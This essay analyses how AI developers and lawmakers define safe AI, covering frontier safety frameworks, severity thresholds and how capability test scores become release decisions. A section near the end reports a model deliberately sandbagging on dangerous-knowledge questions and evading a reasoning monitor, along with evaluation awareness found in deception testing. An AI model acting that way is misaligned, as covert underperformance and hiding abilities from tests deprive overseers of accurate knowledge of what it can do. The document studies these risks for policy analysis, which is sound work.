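# Necessary and sufficient conditions in how AI companies and regulators define safe AI

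## What it means to call an AI system safe

Since 2023, AI companies and legislatures have been writing down when an advanced AI system is safe enough to build and release. Most of the resulting documents deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Hardly anyone would call a system safe if it were likely to cause a catastrophe. It is less clear whether avoiding catastrophe is enough to make a system safe, because the system might still discriminate against job applicants, leak private records or give dangerous medical advice. Companies and lawmakers can leave this question open in their documents and still settle it through their decisions.

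The documents apply to frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a sixteen-company pledge archived by AGORA, defines these as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as models improve. Lawmakers want a measurable threshold and usually choose the amount of computing power used in training. California's 2025 statute sets it at 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53*.

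A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and managing the most severe risks of its models. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Nine of the twelve frameworks published by December 2025 contain such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, for instance, has a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold if it adds safeguards and judges that the risk remaining with them in place, called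 the residual risk, is low enough.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. Using the key is a necessary condition of opening the door without force, because it can't be opened that way without the key. It may not be a sufficient condition, because the door stays shut if someone has bolted it from the inside. Using the key would be sufficient only if the door opened every time someone used it.

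Reversing a conditional shows the difference between a necessary condition and a sufficient one. If a door can be opened only with a key, then "If I opened the door, I used the key" is true, but "If I used the key, I opened the door" is false when the door is also bolted. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, points out that adding more necessary conditions does not guarantee a sufficient one. Air and water are both necessary for human life, for example, but people who have both can still die of cold.

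Applied to AI, the distinction yields three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Avoiding catastrophe is necessary for safety. A system that is likely to cause a catastrophe is unsafe, however good it is otherwise.
2. Avoiding catastrophe is sufficient for safety. A system that will not cause a catastrophe is safe, however bad it is otherwise.
3. Avoiding catastrophe is sufficient in practice. Once a system meets this condition, the process that decides on its release requires nothing more, whatever its designers have written about other harms.

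Someone can accept the necessity claim but reject both sufficiency claims, as many people probably do. The claim of plain sufficiency is about what "safe" means, while the claim of sufficiency in practice is about what people do, so an outsider can check it against their decisions. For example, a company could sincerely deny that avoiding catastrophe is enough to make a model safe, yet run a release process in which only the risk of catastrophe can stop a release.

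All three claims depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and definitions vary. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a proposal for grading the companies' policies from A to F, sets the threshold at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which it describes as somewhat arbitrary. The British government's National Risk Register, a general list of national emergencies, sets it at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage. An accident that killed 5,000 people would therefore be a catastrophe by the British definition but not by the rubric's, unless it also caused $100 billion in economic costs. "Avoiding" a catastrophe is loosely defined too. Companies aim to keep risk at an acceptable level, and according to the rubric, each developer sets that level itself because there is no universal standard.

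A test result can be a reason for thinking that an AI system is safe without making it safe. The encyclopedia illustrates this distinction with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." Lambert's contributions may make seminars good, or he may have a knack for picking good ones, in which case his presence is only a reason for thinking that the seminar was good. Similarly, a model's poor score on questions about pathogens gives its developer a reason for thinking that the model will not help anyone start an epidemic, but the score does not itself prevent one. Better tests can provide stronger evidence that there will be no catastrophe, but no test of weapons knowledge will show whether the model treats loan applicants fairly.

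### A test for sufficiency in practice

We can tell the claims apart by asking what would happen under the document, or what the regulator or court would do, if a system met this condition and failed every other.

A chatbot might know nothing useful about weapons, be unable to break into a computer network and stay under its operator's control, yet still turn down qualified borrowers because of their race, repeat customers' medical details to strangers and encourage despondent users to harm themselves. If the company's frontier safety framework blocks its release, avoiding catastrophe is one of several conditions in that framework. If the framework lets it through but another company policy stops it, avoiding catastrophe is sufficient under the framework but not for release. If nothing stops it until a regulator imposes a fine or an injured user sues, avoiding catastrophe was sufficient in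 practice for release but did not protect the company from liability. If nobody ever acts, it was also sufficient in practice to avoid penalties.

Whether a system counts as safe therefore depends on the decision being made, and the same chatbot can pass for one decision and fail for another. Finding out also takes more than one document. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes frontier frameworks as an additional layer of scrutiny and says many developers also maintain comprehensive policies for a broad spectrum of risks. If so, a framework that doesn't mention discrimination is little evidence of how the company handles it. But the Forum represents the companies that wrote the frameworks, and it makes this claim only about many developers, not all. Judging a given company requires finding its other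 policy and checking whether that policy can delay a release.

### Stated and operative definitions

In *What Are We Talking About?*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger (2005) describes a school district whose official definition of "tardy" differed from the one used in her son's classroom. The district counted any pupil who arrived after the 8:25 bell as tardy. When the family was running late one Wednesday, her son told her not to worry, because his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after first period on Wednesdays, so nobody was ever tardy on those days.

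Haslanger calls the explicit, public concept the manifest concept and the one that people practise the operative concept. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines a group's operative concept more exactly as the one that determines how its members apply a word in particular cases, and its manifest concept as the one they take themselves to be applying. For AI, the stated definition of safety is what a company or legislature has written down, and the operative definition is whatever would let an observer predict its decisions. An observer can look for the operative definition in the criteria for release, the list of people who must sign off, and the breaches that carry a penalty.

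Stated and operative definitions can differ without bad faith. The teacher deceived nobody, and Haslanger treats neither the district's definition nor the classroom's as the real one. The operative definition can also be wider than the stated one. A company with a narrow stated definition, for example, might hold a model back for reasons that aren't in its framework.

### Safety as a property and as a field

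"AI safety" can mean a research field or a property of a system, and mistaking one meaning for the other causes a good deal of confusion.

When safety is treated as a property of a system, it usually covers harm of any size. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define it as a system's avoidance of unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They set no minimum number of victims. One of their examples is a medical AI system that is secure against data theft but unsafe because of its built-in biases. Definitions can also differ over which causes of harm count. Lin and colleagues assign deliberate attack and malicious exploitation to "security", which would exclude much of what companies put in frontier frameworks, since these pay a great deal of attention to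 deliberate misuse. They acknowledge that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two competing conceptions of AI safety as a field. The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, while the Catastrophic Conception limits the field exclusively or primarily to catastrophic harms from future systems. They argue that the field should adopt the wider conception, and they find that researchers often endorse it but work by the narrower one. They quote the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Their evidence is a selection of papers, mission statements and web pages, which shows that the narrow usage exists but not how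 common it is.

Even if every researcher in the field worked only on catastrophic risk, that would not determine which systems are safe. Researchers can specialise in catastrophic risk without believing that other harms are unimportant or that a system free of catastrophic risk is safe. Cardiologists, similarly, specialise in hearts but do not think that a patient with a sound heart and a failing liver is well. However, the way the field is defined may still influence how safe systems are defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the boundaries of a field affect which researchers count as experts in public and political discussion, and those experts may later help write definitions for systems.

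### From voluntary frameworks to law

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, and the smaller developer Magic did so in July. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

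The pledge is a good first case for the thought experiment. Signatories promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model unless they judge that the risks remaining after safeguards would stay below those thresholds. In AGORA's copy, they also promise to prioritise research on the societal risks of frontier models, work on ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images, and report the uses for which a model is unsuitable.

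The chatbot that discriminates and leaks medical details stays below any threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Its maker can also keep the pledge's wider promises by researching the discrimination, reporting it and releasing the chatbot anyway. Apart from a general undertaking to manage risks, nothing in the pledge obliges the company to hold it back. On the wording alone, avoiding severe risk is therefore almost sufficient for release. It is not fully sufficient because the signatories left "severe" undefined, so a company could set a threshold for large-scale discrimination, and because the pledge is voluntary, so a company can add its own conditions. The signatories did not all have the same dangers in mind. When Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, welcomed the commitments, he listed pressing concerns that included misinformation, data security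 and bias.

Four more companies had joined by December 2025, bringing the total to twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, named six that had still not produced the framework they promised, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

In 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* raised the possibility that governments would incorporate the frameworks into regulation, and they soon did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and most of its provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The law requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the EU AI Act agree to define measurable tiers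 for each systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. By June 2026, New York had the RAISE Act and Illinois had SB 315, and OpenAI was proposing a federal framework that would codify such state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

One company may now work under several definitions at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers "catastrophic risks" as California defines them and also serves as the public summary of how OpenAI handles "systemic risks" under the European code. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, and that framework's central term is "severe harm", which OpenAI defines itself.

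## Which harms the companies' safety frameworks cover

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm in its first footnote as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Severity is only one of five criteria OpenAI applies, so the framework does not automatically cover every danger of that size.

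The criteria apply to a model's capabilities and the risks they create. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. When a capability creates a risk that meets all five criteria, OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category, tests for it before each covered release, and prepares safeguards in advance. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. The scheme is poorly suited to harms that depend little on capability, such as rejecting loan applicants because of their race, which a weak model can do as easily as a strong one.

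### The five criteria

OpenAI drew the criteria partly from Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. OpenAI added measurability to Meta's four criteria and replaced "catastrophic" with "severe".

A risk is *plausible* if someone can trace a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. This excludes fears for which nobody can describe such a path. It also excludes any danger whose mechanism nobody has thought of yet, which is probably unavoidable when a company has to write its list in advance.

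A risk is *measurable* if OpenAI can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for harm. Meeting this criterion depends as much on the state of testing as on the danger itself, so a large and real danger can fail it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the tracked list to a lower tier, explaining that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. OpenAI did not say which criterion these capabilities failed, but its reasons concern plausibility and measurement rather than the severity of the harm.

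The footnote defines *severe*. A cyberattack that killed 300 people and cost $20 billion would fall below both the casualty threshold and the economic one. However, the footnote doesn't require the deaths to happen in a single event. If a medical chatbot's bad advice killed ten people a week, it would kill 2,000 in a little under four years, which could count as severe harm under OpenAI's wording. It is unclear whether OpenAI would add up deaths in this way.

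A *net new* outcome is one that people could not bring about with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI. The fixed date stops the baseline from rising with every new generation of models. OpenAI also counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker, so much depends on how strictly it reads the criterion. A strict reading excludes most familiar harms, such as discriminatory lending and bad medical advice, because they existed long before 2021, while a generous one could include any old harm that AI makes much cheaper.

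Finally, a risk must be *instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. The medical chatbot would probably not meet this criterion. The first deaths would be irreversible, but they could alert OpenAI, which could then correct the model before thousands more people died. The criterion is reasonable because a company can learn from a slow harm as it happens but has to prepare for an epidemic beforehand. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, presents the criteria as a way of choosing what to prepare for in advance. But this criterion depends on whether a remedy is feasible, and a remedy helps only if somebody notices the harm and applies it. Ten deaths a week among millions of users might go unnoticed for a long time.

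OpenAI treats each criterion as necessary for tracking and the five together as sufficient, but it applies them with some flexibility. For example, it tracks AI self-improvement because very rapid progress could have severe consequences that are hard to predict, and because the company might become unable to oversee its own systems. This argument is reasonable, but the link from faster AI research to severe harm is indirect, and people could make similar arguments for capabilities that OpenAI leaves out.

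OpenAI has a tier below the tracked list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The five categories are acting autonomously over long periods, deliberately underperforming on tests, surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these, which are accounts of how a harm could come about, and to improve the available tests. A few categories also require a specific response. For example, if a model seems to be hiding its abilities, OpenAI is supposed to find a way around this or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

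### How persuasion left the framework and came back

The first version of OpenAI's framework, a beta, tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (OpenAI, 2023). A model would reach Critical, the highest level, in this category if it could produce content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

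The 2025 version dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI wrote that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criteria they failed. The most likely are "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", because propaganda is old and public opinion usually changes slowly and can change back. These reasons do not apply well to a model at the 2023 Critical level. Nobody in 2021 had a tool that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and such a tool could do a great deal of damage before anyone responded.

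OpenAI's stated reason is that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It cited its work on technical standards for showing where content came from and its support for legislation on the same subject in Florida and California. But the need for a society-wide response is not one of the five criteria, and it also applies to the tracked categories. For example, OpenAI's plans for the most dangerous biological capabilities include contributing to public policy and pandemic preparedness.

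The blogger thezvi makes much the same objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that many aspects of persuasion call for a societal response but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also asked OpenAI's o3 model about the company's argument. The reply described it as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and included a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a Research Category. A chatbot's output is weak evidence, but the recommendation is hard to rebut, because Research Categories are for capabilities that fail the criteria. Failing them therefore can't explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of that tier too. OpenAI must have had another reason, perhaps a belief that persuasion cannot cause severe harm or a preference for dealing with it elsewhere.

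OpenAI said "elsewhere" meant its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave; its limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and its investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. The Model Spec shapes the model itself, while the other two measures mainly restrain users.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought persuasion back in May 2026 under the name harmful manipulation. OpenAI wrote the document to meet legal duties, including a requirement in the European code of practice to assess this risk. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The document has tables with three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI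 describes its approach as still exploratory because manipulation is such a new area of systemic risk. This is odd, since it had published a Critical level for persuasion in 2023. It also argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before release. That may be right for influence operations, which become visible only when someone runs one. But under this approach, no defined level of manipulative ability would delay a release.

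### A lower bar with the same thresholds

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets a much lower bar for severity. Its definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" in the *Preparedness Framework* means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, that framework's bar is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial losses.

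The figures come from California's statute, but California counts deaths and serious injuries together, whereas OpenAI mentions only deaths. An incident that killed ten people and seriously injured 60 would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. This looks more like loose drafting than an attempt to narrow the law's definition, because OpenAI introduces the figures with the word "including" and says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

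OpenAI's newer document sets a severity bar 40 times lower, but its thresholds hardly changed. In the older framework, a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The newer document's second tier describes the same ability in nearly the same words, and its third tiers for biology and cybersecurity repeat the older Critical thresholds. The number of deaths in a definition may therefore affect which risks a company has to consider, but the safeguards take effect when a model has the ability a threshold describes.

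The text OpenAI wrote to comply with the law has a wider scope on severity and manipulation than its *Preparedness Framework*, even though OpenAI says the framework contains practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

### The revision OpenAI announced in August 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*. It did so because one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023.

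In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model at that level, still using the existing framework. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was working on a framework to codify its new practices for training. OpenAI gave no publication date, and by the end of November it had apparently not published a new version.

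OpenAI has announced that it wants to combine monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release, instead of concentrating on the moment before release. It didn't mention the five criteria, the severity bar or persuasion in the announcement. These changes could make the framework much stricter about cyberattacks without covering any new kind of harm.

### Anthropic's "plain meaning"

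Anthropic's description of catastrophic risk no longer includes a general figure. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, described catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, uses the term for the most severe potential harms of advanced AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic gives the term its "plain meaning" and deals with statutory definitions, including California's, in separate compliance documents.

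The new examples are far graver than the old figures. An accident that killed 5,000 people in one city would have counted as a catastrophe in 2023, and it would also be severe harm by OpenAI's definition. It is doubtful that such an accident would count under version 3.4, since it would neither threaten humanity's existence nor destabilise global systems. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic does give a benchmark in a footnote, which refers to events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which killed millions.

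A definition without numbers can also cover harms that a death toll would miss. One of Anthropic's thresholds is for AI that could automate the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself, where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Another is for AI that could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Either threshold can apply even if nobody dies. However, outsiders have less to hold the company to, because it is harder to check whether an incident fundamentally destabilised a global system than whether it killed thousands of people.

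As with OpenAI, an outsider can learn more from the thresholds than from the definition. Version 3.4 keeps version 2.2's threshold for helping people with basic technical training with weapons, but no longer applies it to radiological and nuclear weapons. These descriptions change often. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of the policy between February and May 2026. The 26 May version revised the threshold for novel weapons, and version 3.4 followed six weeks later.

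### Other companies' lists

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covered models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and that would be expected to cause harm on a severe scale as a result. Google DeepMind could be wrong to think that it can test for this. But the two companies were building similar products and had similar concerns, so OpenAI's decision to exclude persuasion was a judgement on which reasonable developers differed.

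The frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and xAI published in 2025 each covered a short list of extreme dangers. Meta covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft covered those as well as radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced autonomy. xAI divided its framework between malicious use (mainly weapons and cyberattacks) and loss of control.

Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks cover a wider range of harms. Nvidia listed unlawful discrimination at scale as a frontier risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, wrote about misuse such as cybercrime and child sexual exploitation, and about ordinary use in which an inaccurate output harms a person or a group. Both documents would cover a chatbot that rejects borrowers because of their race. Cohere's emphasis makes commercial sense because a bank's use of a model is more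 likely to lead to a discrimination claim than to a pandemic. The two documents show that a company can include everyday harms in a frontier framework, though it is harder to specify how much of a harm should stop a release.

The bars for severity differ widely, even between documents from the same company:

| Framework | Harm to people | Financial loss | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework beta (2023) | Severe harm to or death of many people | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes existential risk |
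| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No requirement of a single incident |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | From a single incident |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 (2023) | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Directly caused by a model |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (2026) | No general figure | No general figure | Existential threats or destabilised global systems |
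| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | No figure | No figure | Large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | No figure | No figure | Severe harm |

### What the companies say about other harms

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are also concerned with harms short of catastrophe. OpenAI writes that its safety measures address "a broad spectrum of risks, including many with harms below this severity", and says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important", and refers readers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

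Some evidence supports these statements. In its policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) lists youth safety alongside the safety of frontier models under the heading "Safety". OpenAI's *Safety* news page includes a community safety report and a post about new protections for teenagers, both from 30 October. OpenAI therefore ordinarily uses the word "safety" to cover harms much less severe than those its framework covers. In the terms of the previous section, both companies deny that avoiding catastrophe is sufficient for safety.

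The other policies commit the companies to less, however. A usage policy is mainly a set of rules for customers. Anthropic's lets it cut off someone who uses its models to harass people, but doesn't commit the company to withholding a model that treats people unfairly. Research on societal impacts may reveal such a problem, but it doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. OpenAI's Model Spec does describe how the company's own models should behave, but OpenAI can change it. OpenAI also has an internal plan for responding to safety incidents, which covers more than the incidents it must report by law, but the plan applies only after something has gone wrong.

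Legislation has widened this gap. A large developer that breaks a promise in its framework may now also violate California's statute, which imposes no such duty to follow a usage policy or a model specification. Companies are held responsible for discrimination, privacy violations and dangerous advice under the laws that apply to any business, mostly after someone has been hurt.

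## How a capability test becomes a decision to release

Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, it runs automated tests of what the model can do in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have become dangerous. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has reached neither of OpenAI's two danger levels, High and Critical, and "recommend no further action".

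A release on those grounds depends on a chain of inference:

1. The model scored below the indicative thresholds.
2. Therefore it lacks the dangerous capabilities.
3. Therefore it poses no severe risk.
4. Therefore OpenAI may release it.

The group doesn't have to reason this way. It can order a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts, and OpenAI says it considers all the available evidence, including how sound the tests are. But the group can also decide from the scores alone, and if it does, it treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one at each "therefore."

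### From a low score to a release

A model that lacks a capability will nearly always score low on a good test of it, so a low score is roughly a necessary condition of lacking the capability. Anyone who concludes from a low score that the capability is missing treats that necessary condition as sufficient. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and regards any one-time attempt to measure a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which means that a test can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is harmless.

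The biology tests for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much a release decision depends on the inference from a test score to what a model can do. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, describes four tests for the Critical level, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen or could make a biological threat without human help. In one test, Astra had to predict which variants of a viral shell would package correctly, and it scored 0.528, below the threshold of 0.600. In the other three, it also fell short in predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein, the entry of bat coronaviruses into cells, and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

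OpenAI uses these tasks as proxies for the ability to design a weapon, though none is itself a step in making one. It calls its thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. All four tests concern design, but OpenAI, with the help of outside scientists, has identified four other bottlenecks for an expert working on a new pathogen: coming up with ideas, laboratory work, operations and automation. A model that is mediocre at predicting mutations could still help an expert a good deal with one of those.

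Even if the tests are right and the model has none of the capabilities that OpenAI tracks, it could still pose a severe risk through a capability that OpenAI doesn't track, such as persuasion, or one it only researches, such as replicating itself without human help. The risk also depends on how people use the model. A customer might connect it to laboratory equipment, or a programmer might write software that lets it work for days without supervision. OpenAI reassesses a model after changes like these, but only if somebody recognizes that they are significant.

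The last inference is from the absence of severe risk to permission to release, and here the narrow definition of safety affects the decision. When OpenAI announced the 2025 framework, it said that the advisory group assesses the residual risk and recommends whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The reports the group reviews to do this cover severe harm. So in this process "safe" means that the risk of severe harm is low enough, whatever OpenAI means by the word elsewhere.

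If a model scores above the thresholds, staff write a second report on its safeguards, and the advisory group has to be confident that these "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this standard is so vague that it sounds "necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". The objection is fair, because saying that safeguards are adequate whenever they reduce the risk enough is always correct but gives no guidance on how much is enough. OpenAI does publish examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. Google DeepMind (2025) also ends its assessments with a judgement, which it calls an explicit determination of "risk acceptability".

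### How much a pass proves

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a model is dangerous after it has passed a test. This probability depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test, how often the test detects dangerous models, and how often it flags harmless ones.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 have a dangerous capability. The test wrongly flags 5% of the 900 harmless models, so 855 of them pass. If it catches 90% of the dangerous models, ten of those pass too, and a model that passes has a 10/865 chance of being dangerous, or about 1.2%. If the test catches only 60%, 40 dangerous models pass, and the chance is 40/895, or about 4.5%, which is almost four times as high.

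The starting probability matters just as much, and it probably rises as models improve:

| Share of dangerous models that the test catches | Chance of danger after a pass, if it was 10% before | Chance of danger after a pass, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |

In the last row, the test flags dangerous models no more often than harmless ones, so a pass tells the developer nothing.

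Several tests are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If a model had a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, passing two independent tests, each with a 60% catch rate, lowers that chance to about 1.9%. But if both tests would miss the danger for the same reason, for example because the model hides its abilities whenever it recognises a test, the second pass adds almost no evidence of safety. This is a reason for caution about Astra's four low biology scores.

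These figures are illustrative. Developers can't easily measure a real test's catch rate because they have few models known to be dangerous to try it on. The chance of catastrophe is also lower than the 4.5% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, since somebody would still have to misuse the model and succeed.

### Why tests miss dangerous models

Testers have to get a model to show everything it can do, which researchers call elicitation. Poor elicitation lowers the catch rate. For example, Astra scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the threshold of 80%. But it had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. A tester who counted the refusals as wrong answers would have mistaken them for a lack of knowledge.

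The result of a capability test can also depend on how long the test runs. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser and let it run up to 64 assistant agents at once. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. The version it broke into turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

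OpenAI tries to prevent such errors by testing versions of a model that rarely refuse and by giving them the best available tools. These methods assume that the model performs as well as it can, but a model could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

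That experiment shows an ability, which Astra used because OpenAI told it to. There is less evidence about what the model does unprompted, partly because its output often refers to the possibility that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI models for deception, found such references in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. At the high setting, the figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7%. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo had only three days to run them and said that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

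OpenAI has some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain all of Astra's good behaviour. It replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with both models, and Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out the cases in which either model wrote that it suspected a test, the reduction was about 57%. This is only partly reassuring, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did.

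### When a competitor has already taken the risk

Companies are too quick to think that they have met the necessary condition of avoiding catastrophe. Two changes have also made that condition less firm than it has looked so far.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a section on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models. It must first rigorously confirm such a release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing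 anything above "medium" risk.

The clause has a sensible rationale. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, withholding a similar one prevents little harm and deprives defenders of a useful tool. But the clause has a developer judge whether its release makes a catastrophe noticeably more likely, rather than whether a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a rival's model has raised the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic from 1% to 3%, and OpenAI's release would raise it to 3.1%. OpenAI could consider that increase negligible even though the total risk may be intolerable. If ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points on this reasoning, the risk rises by a full percentage point, though none of them considers its own contribution significant. Promising to stay safer than the other developer doesn't solve this, because the comparison is with the least careful company.

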